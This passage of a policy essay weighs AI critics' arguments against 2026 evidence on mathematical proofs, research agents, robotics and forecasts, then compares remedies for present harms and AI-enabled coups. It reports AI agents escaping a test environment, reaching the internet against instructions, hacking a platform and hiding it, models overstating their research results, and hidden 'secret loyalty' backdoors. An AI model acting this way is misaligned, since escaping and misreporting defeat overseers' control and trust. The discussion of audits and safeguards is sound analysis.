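Mathematics is the hardest test of the performance claims. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that answered the decades-old invariant subspace problem. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026),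 on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper constructs a counterexample.

These results avoid three of the critics' best objections to ordinary AI tests. Nobody could have trained the models on the answers, because nobody had them. Computer programs checked each step, so no human reader could have mistaken fluent nonsense for a proof. The companies' financial interest in the outcome also doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

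Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argued that people often mistake better presentation of language for better reasoning. This is a real danger in conversation. In 1966, according to Bender's article, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA could keep a conversation going by turning the user's statements into questions. But a proof checker tests only whether the steps of a proof are valid, so the quality of the prose doesn't affect its result.

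Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, worried that developers were testing for obedient students, when science needs people who challenge what they have learned. The concern was reasonable, and AI Now quoted it approvingly in 2025. Then, in October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve a certain logic problem. Many other results in computer science depended on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes one of two refutations. A Claude model found the core of this refutation without human input, though its training text would have been full of papers that took the hypothesis for granted.

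AI Now also cited scholars, including Bender and Henry Farrell, for the view that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made, not create. If this means that AI cannot produce important results that people didn't already have, it's now false. AI's proofs may well recombine existing techniques, but so does most human mathematics. If "remixing" includes solving problems that defeated experts for decades, a machine that only remixes could also design a weapon or run a bank.

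Gebru and Bender published their op-ed before any of these results. They may have been right that the summer's mathematics was less novel than the companies suggested, but the autumn's results refuted their wider conclusion that such breakthroughs were mostly marketing.

Results are similar in science where problems have definite answers. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifty unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers seemed wrong until the researchers found the mistakes in the human solutions. Because the problems were unpublished, Gebru's complaint about testing on training data doesn't apply.

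### Work without an answer key

AI does much worse when nobody can quickly check the result. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 7, 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

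In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

One reason the same kind of system can settle a famous conjecture and fail at this is that a proof checker can reject wrong proofs automatically. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. A developer who runs 5,000 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, and a proof checker will find it. Without a checker, somebody has to read 5,000 plausible proposals to find it. Developers can also use the checker's results to train the next model, so the advantage on problems with checkable answers grows.

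A new training method can be checked too, but each check is an experiment that uses expensive chips. So the line between the two kinds of task depends partly on cost, and it may move as experiments get cheaper or models get better at choosing which ones to run. In Epoch AI's test, two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because they already had information about the human method.

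The contrast between these failures and the proofs supports part of AI Now's 2025 argument, which called difficult exams with clear answers a poor proxy for what companies were promising. It also supports Gebru's complaint about unreliability, since exaggerating results is a liability in research.

Bender distinguishes a modest kind of generality, in which a system works on examples its builders held back from training, from an ambitious kind, in which it learns as flexibly as people do. Current systems go far beyond the modest kind. Evidence from open-ended research suggests that they haven't yet reached the ambitious kind, but it doesn't show that they never will.

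The gap matters most for scenarios in which AI has to manage something complicated without immediate feedback on how well it is doing. Automating AI research is one such scenario, so a developer can't yet count on a runaway lead. Others are taking over a ministry and planning a seizure of power. The gap matters less for reading a population's messages, because an official can check a sample of the results and the system can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

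### A robot that succeeds six times in ten

Richards and colleagues also argued in 2023 that robotics wasn't developing nearly as fast as AI. An economy that didn't need people would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data center construction, which they considered unlikely for the foreseeable future. They were discussing whether AI might exterminate humanity, but making human labor fully obsolete would require the same machines.

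Their point about robots still has considerable support. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

A robot with that success rate would complete ten such tasks in a row less than 1 percent of the time, if each attempt were independent. To complete all ten 90 percent of the time, it would have to succeed at each one about 99 percent of the time. Warehouse robots can often try again after a failure, but a robot arresting an armed person may not get a second attempt. One that drops its weapon in a crowd could make things much worse for its commander.

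The result is a poor guide to what purpose-built robots can do. Simulation removes many real-world difficulties, but the models also weren't designed for the job. Their ability to do it at all counts against Bender's claim that AI only looks like one flexible technology because marketing lumps separate, purpose-built systems together. A language model that moves a humanoid through ten tasks it wasn't built for is not purpose-built in the same sense as a chess program or protein model, though her claim does hold for those.

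### When the disagreement is about words

No experiment could show whether large models are truly intelligent until people agreed on what that would mean. The scenarios don't depend on the answer. Detaining a protester or replacing a company's accountants would have the same effect on those people even if the machines involved understood nothing and were only "synthetic text extruding machines".

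When a critic says that AI isn't intelligent, it helps to ask what they think it can't do. Evidence has refuted the claim that AI can't produce a new result in mathematics, but it still supports the claim that AI can't reliably run a research project. If the critic would deny that AI is intelligent whatever it did, the denial may be philosophically interesting, but it isn't a reason to worry less about coups or wages.

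Bender's complaint about the word "AI" is useful here. People who hear that AI has settled a major conjecture may assume that robot soldiers are close, because the same word covers both. But the capabilities in the table develop at different speeds, and a breakthrough in mathematics is weak evidence that robots will soon be able to search a building.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This milestone is somewhat beyond AGI, which need only match capable people. Assuming it comes this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction.

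These dates fall within the working lives of many people now in their twenties, so they give little support to Karpf's claim that the AI future is vaporware. They also don't support executives who promise such systems within a few years. The institute ran its poll in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, so the same people might answer differently now. The question also leaves out the probability respondents would give to the milestone not arriving this century, which makes the dates look more certain than they are.

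People inside the industry expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Anthropic's employees have seen more of the technology, but many also have a financial interest in its success, and people who doubt the technology may not apply for jobs there. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed about how to extrapolate from it.

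The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of what happened in mathematics. His inference assumes that other fields will follow mathematics, and the tests of open-ended research are a reason to doubt that. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

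These forecasts are too far apart to justify planning around a single date. But anyone who puts the chance of these systems near zero now needs to explain why progress will stop, and the fact that the companies profit from the opposite belief doesn't explain that.

### Slow institutions and fast buyers

Of the critics' positions, Kapoor and colleagues' view best fits the evidence of late 2026. AI can settle problems that generations of mathematicians could not, yet American output per hour grew by an ordinary 2.1 percent in a year. If capability alone determined AI's effects, the economy should have changed more by now. Hospitals, courts and insurers have to change their rules, retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a more capable model doesn't do this for them. A skeptic of this view could answer that AI able to do open-ended work would remove many of these delays,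 because it could run new companies that have no old routines to change. There is little evidence so far for or against this.

Delays of this kind would protect people unevenly. If AI became able to do most office work in 2032 and the average organization took fifteen years to reorganize around it, workers would have until about 2047 to find other ways to keep their income and influence. Full obsolescence would take longer because it requires changes in every industry.

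A coup with military AI requires adoption by one large buyer, not by the whole economy. Governments under pressure from a rival have sometimes rearmed within a few years, so an army could have its robots while hospitals were still resolving questions of liability. But Pentagon procurement can also be very slow, and the necessary robots don't yet exist. If they did, a few officials and legislators could decide to buy them without waiting for the rest of society to adopt AI.

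## Whether one theory and one set of remedies fits both

The remedies proposed by critics of AI's present harms and by safety researchers only partly overlap, and some of them get in each other's way. A nurses' union, for example, can delay a hospital's use of AI but has no say over what an army buys, so one campaign may not prevent both worse jobs and coups. Some writers still make a good case for an alliance between the two groups, arguing that present and future harms come from the same process.

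### The case for a single theory

The simplest single theory is that AI does harm because a few companies can impose risks on everyone else without their consent. A company that sells a biased hiring filter decides for people who had no say, and so does a company that builds a system it might not be able to control. On this view, the same companies are responsible and the remedy is to curb their power, whether AI is close to superintelligence or is only what Bender and her coauthors called a "stochastic parrot", a program that pieces words together without understanding them.

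But it does matter how bad the harm could be. A town may reasonably accept a noisy factory for the jobs, but not one with a serious chance of blowing up. If AI can only do moderate harm, its benefits might outweigh that harm, and the case for regulating it is stronger than the case for stopping it.

In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today." Safety researchers use "existential risk" only for risks of permanent disaster. Courts can still break up today's companies and voters can still tax them, so calling this concentration an existential risk requires explaining how the damage would become permanent.

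Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. The usual fear is of a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI does many smaller kinds of damage, which weaken society until it collapses permanently after a further shock. In the 2040 that Kasirzadeh imagines, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of all wealth, and people can't tell real news from fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

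Small harms can add up quickly. Suppose a society can cope with two serious crises in a year but not three, and faces five possible crises, each with an independent 10 percent chance of happening that year. The chance of three or more is 0.9 percent. If AI doubles the chance of each crisis to 20 percent, that rises to 5.8 percent, more than six times as high. It would be higher still if one crisis made the others more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects. So reducing ordinary harms might do a lot to prevent a catastrophe.

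One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker one to think it would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh's theory also connects today's harms to a breakdown, in which power stations fail and governments cannot act, rather than to a few people taking control. A ruler with a robot army needs working power stations, as does an economy that runs without workers. A breakdown could still help a would-be ruler, since people in a crisis may accept emergency powers they would otherwise resist, but somebody would then have to seize and keep those powers.

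In a September 2026 Jacobin article, Leigh Phillips asks the left only to accept that AI can be both overhyped and dangerous, which is less than accepting a single theory would require. Phillips wrote after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet against instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The socialist author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Phillips answers with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which false alarms are dangerous because wolves exist.

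Phillips adds that many people who warn about AI, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, have nothing to gain from hype. That weakens the claim that all such warnings are marketing. But Bailey was warning about the systems that banks run on, not about extinction. His example best supports Phillips's more modest point that AI could be far more dangerous than skeptics admit, even if it never threatens the whole human species.

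### Different causes and different scales

Other writers doubt that the dangers have one cause. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish AI that pursues the wrong goals, people who use AI to do harm, organizations that fail, and competitors that deploy systems unsafely. These problems can interact, but they may have different causes and require different safeguards. For example, more testing might stop a company from rushing out a faulty product, but it would not stop a general from misusing one that works.

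Some safety researchers also think the future dangers are much larger. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks the possibility that machines might replace us as the most intelligent beings is a more serious threat than discrimination by machines. Hinton adds that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention.

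Much of the disagreement about scale is a disagreement about probability. A 1 percent chance of ruining eight billion lives amounts, on average, to 80 million ruined lives, which would outweigh most present harms. At one in a million, the average is 8,000, fewer than the number of people the Dutch benefits system falsely accused. Many critics think the chance is closer to one in a million, or too speculative to put a number on. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI should make people more skeptical of near-term catastrophe. That argument was reasonable, but the escape of OpenAI's agents less than a year later weakens it. The agents defied their instructions and tried to hide what they had done, though they did not cause a catastrophe.

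### Does talk of extinction distract?

Gebru and the AI Now Institute have another reason to refuse an alliance. They think talk of extinction makes present harms worse by drawing attention away from them and helping companies shape their own regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by some of the same people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

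Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four claims. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, let companies turn discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The paper finds the evidence for the first two weak. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the worry. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others who don't share their financial interests. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so Uuk is not a neutral judge either.)

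The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they had participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI as a threat to humanity, AI's immediate harms, such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

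The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered those harms more likely than catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the warnings lowered the rated severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four results to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

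The experiments are therefore strong evidence that an alarming headline doesn't make readers forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about officials and funders, whose time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make existing harms less visible.

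The evidence on institutions is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, fairness and human rights. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, months after the warnings became front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, more per year than its previous grant. Häggström reports that AI ethics as a whole gained attention and resources that year, though the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 make it hard to say why.

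The experiments don't test the separate charge of regulatory capture, because companies could still write the rules even if the public worried about every kind of harm. Strict rules can also help large companies. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent from one that earns $50 million. Yet much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, which is hard to explain if such laws serve its interests. The critics have a stronger case against voluntary commitments, which companies can write and withdraw as they like.

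Safety researchers are accused of distracting the public, and Schneier and Sanders worry that the fight over data centers, which many critics lead, does so too by obscuring the political influence of the companies that build them.

### One moratorium, two reasons

People with different theories can support the same law. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data center construction until Congress regulated AI. Sanders wanted the bill to slow AI's advancement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented it as a way to stop technology oligarchs from gaining power at everyone else's expense.

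In July, The Nation's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong* accused Sanders of believing the industry's exaggerations and praised Ocasio-Cortez for listening to experts and people AI had already harmed. But it also called a moratorium essential. By August, New York had passed one and fourteen other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*.

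The alliance is harder to maintain when a law makes sense for only one of the reasons. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the country had a strict safety system. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to campaign for banning it, and may fear that a ban would make it seem more plausible.

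### What each remedy would do

If present harms and future dangers have the same cause, removing it should reduce both. A shared remedy doesn't prove a shared cause, since a seat belt helps whether a drunk driver or an icy road caused the crash. But if removing a supposed cause would leave a danger just as likely, that danger must have some other cause.

If a government split every large AI company into three, customers might pay less and start-ups might stop depending on the giants. But a president could still buy obedient robots from any of the new companies, and competition would push employers to automate at least as fast as before. So corporate concentration can't be the main cause of all these dangers. A broader theory is that the danger comes from any power nobody can check. This covers the president, but it fits automation less well, because workers could become obsolete even if nobody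 had the power to decide it. It also gives a government little help in choosing between breaking up a company and auditing its models.

The first four remedies in the table are from the AI Now Institute's program and the last four from Forethought's.

| Remedy | Today's harms | AI-enabled coup | Obsolescence of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Gives customers and start-ups more choice | Makes exclusive access less likely | Little effect, since competitors also automate |
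| Limits on data centers | Spare some towns higher bills and give them leverage | Delay the most capable AI | Delay it |
| Stronger unions | Improve pay and working conditions | Protect staff who refuse or report a plot | Help only while employers need workers |
| Bans on some uses | Stop the practices they cover | Help if they cover military and political uses | Can reserve some jobs for people |
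| Audits for secret loyalties | Little effect | Make a hidden plot harder | No effect |
| Several suppliers for military AI | Reduce dependence on one company | Limit the damage one supplier can do | No effect |
| Shared access to capabilities | Lets outsiders check companies' claims | Gives opponents comparable AI | Little effect unless people also share the income |
| Rules on lawful use | Help where the harm is already illegal | Make AI refuse to take part | No effect |

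The two programs overlap most in limiting dependence on one supplier. AI Now wants to reduce the tech giants' control over cloud computing, models and customers. Forethought recommends something similar, which it calls "vertical disintegration". It would encourage separate companies to adapt models and sell access to them, and discourage AI developers from designing their own chips. AI Now is mainly concerned about a dominant company's power over its customers and workers, while Forethought wants more independent people who could refuse to help a plotter.

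These aims can require different tests of success. An army might buy drones from five contractors that all used the same developer's AI to write the drones' software. A competition authority would count five suppliers, but Forethought would count one possible source of secret loyalties.

Both groups also want outsiders to inspect AI systems. Forethought would give independent auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code. It also suggests that developers record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that a mismatch would reveal any secret change made later.

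Auditors looking for discrimination could use much of the same access, but they would look for different things, such as whether a model rejects equally qualified men and women at different rates. A secret loyalty might appear only when one person gives a particular order, so a model could pass every fairness test and still have one. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI ethics and AI safety, found that ethics papers concentrate on bias and fairness, and that only safety papers used the vocabulary of backdoor attacks, in which someone hides a trigger in a model. Each field therefore has skills that the other's auditors would need.

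Governments can demand such access when AI companies ask them for help. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* describes the companies seeking federal funding and regulatory support for chips, data centers and energy. A government could make this support conditional on outside audits, which would serve both programs even if the argument about superintelligence remains unsettled.

### Where the remedies conflict

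More competition can make developers less careful. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months searching a new model for secret loyalties and still be in the lead. If a rival is only one month behind, the developer loses its lead by doing the same search. A law that requires every developer to do the search removes this problem within one country, but not between countries.

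Having more developers also means having more executives who might attempt a coup. Suppose the head of a single dominant developer has a 2 percent chance of trying and, if they try, a 50 percent chance of succeeding, for a total risk of 1 percent. If there are five developers and each head has the same 2 percent chance of trying, an attempt is almost five times as likely. The total risk then falls only if rivals cut each attempt's chance of success below about 10 percent. That seems plausible if the rivals inspect one another's products, but much less so if they only compete for customers.

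Limits on data centers can work against antitrust action. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* opposes the construction partly because, by one estimate, it will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay off. But a ban on new data centers would make existing ones more valuable, and five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. A moratorium could therefore shield these companies from new competitors, even as it protects towns from construction. Congress could reduce this effect by requiring these companies to rent computing power to rivals on equal terms.

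AI would also keep improving during a moratorium. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the same data centers could do nine times as much after two years. Progress would probably slow, because researchers need chips for experiments, but governments would still get cheaper surveillance.

Safety measures can in turn concentrate power. If a developer withheld a model that finds weaknesses in banks' software because criminals could use it, its own executives would have a tool that nobody else had. Forethought calls the danger of such misuse proliferation risk and weighs it against the risk of a coup. It proposes sharing strategic advice widely, giving cyber tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons development. If a developer wants nobody to use a capability, including its own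 executives, the safeguards have to be impossible to bypass, because a person who got around them would have exclusive access.

The programs also differ over how far to trust the government. AI Now wants public authorities to restrain companies, but Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters. If Congress let the president decide which AI companies could operate, that might curb the largest ones but also give the president control over them. Forethought proposes keeping legislators from every major party informed and writing contracts that let either the government or the company veto especially dangerous projects. Critics might accept the first safeguard but object to the second, because it gives unelected executives a veto over elected officials.

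Strikes are compatible with both programs, but they stop working once an employer can replace the strikers. Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI can do their jobs, and that separate human teams control different stages of building a model. Unions could bargain for both now, while developers still need their members. A staff committee with a legal right to block the release of a model that failed an audit could still use that right when the company no longer needed the staff, as long as a court would enforce it.
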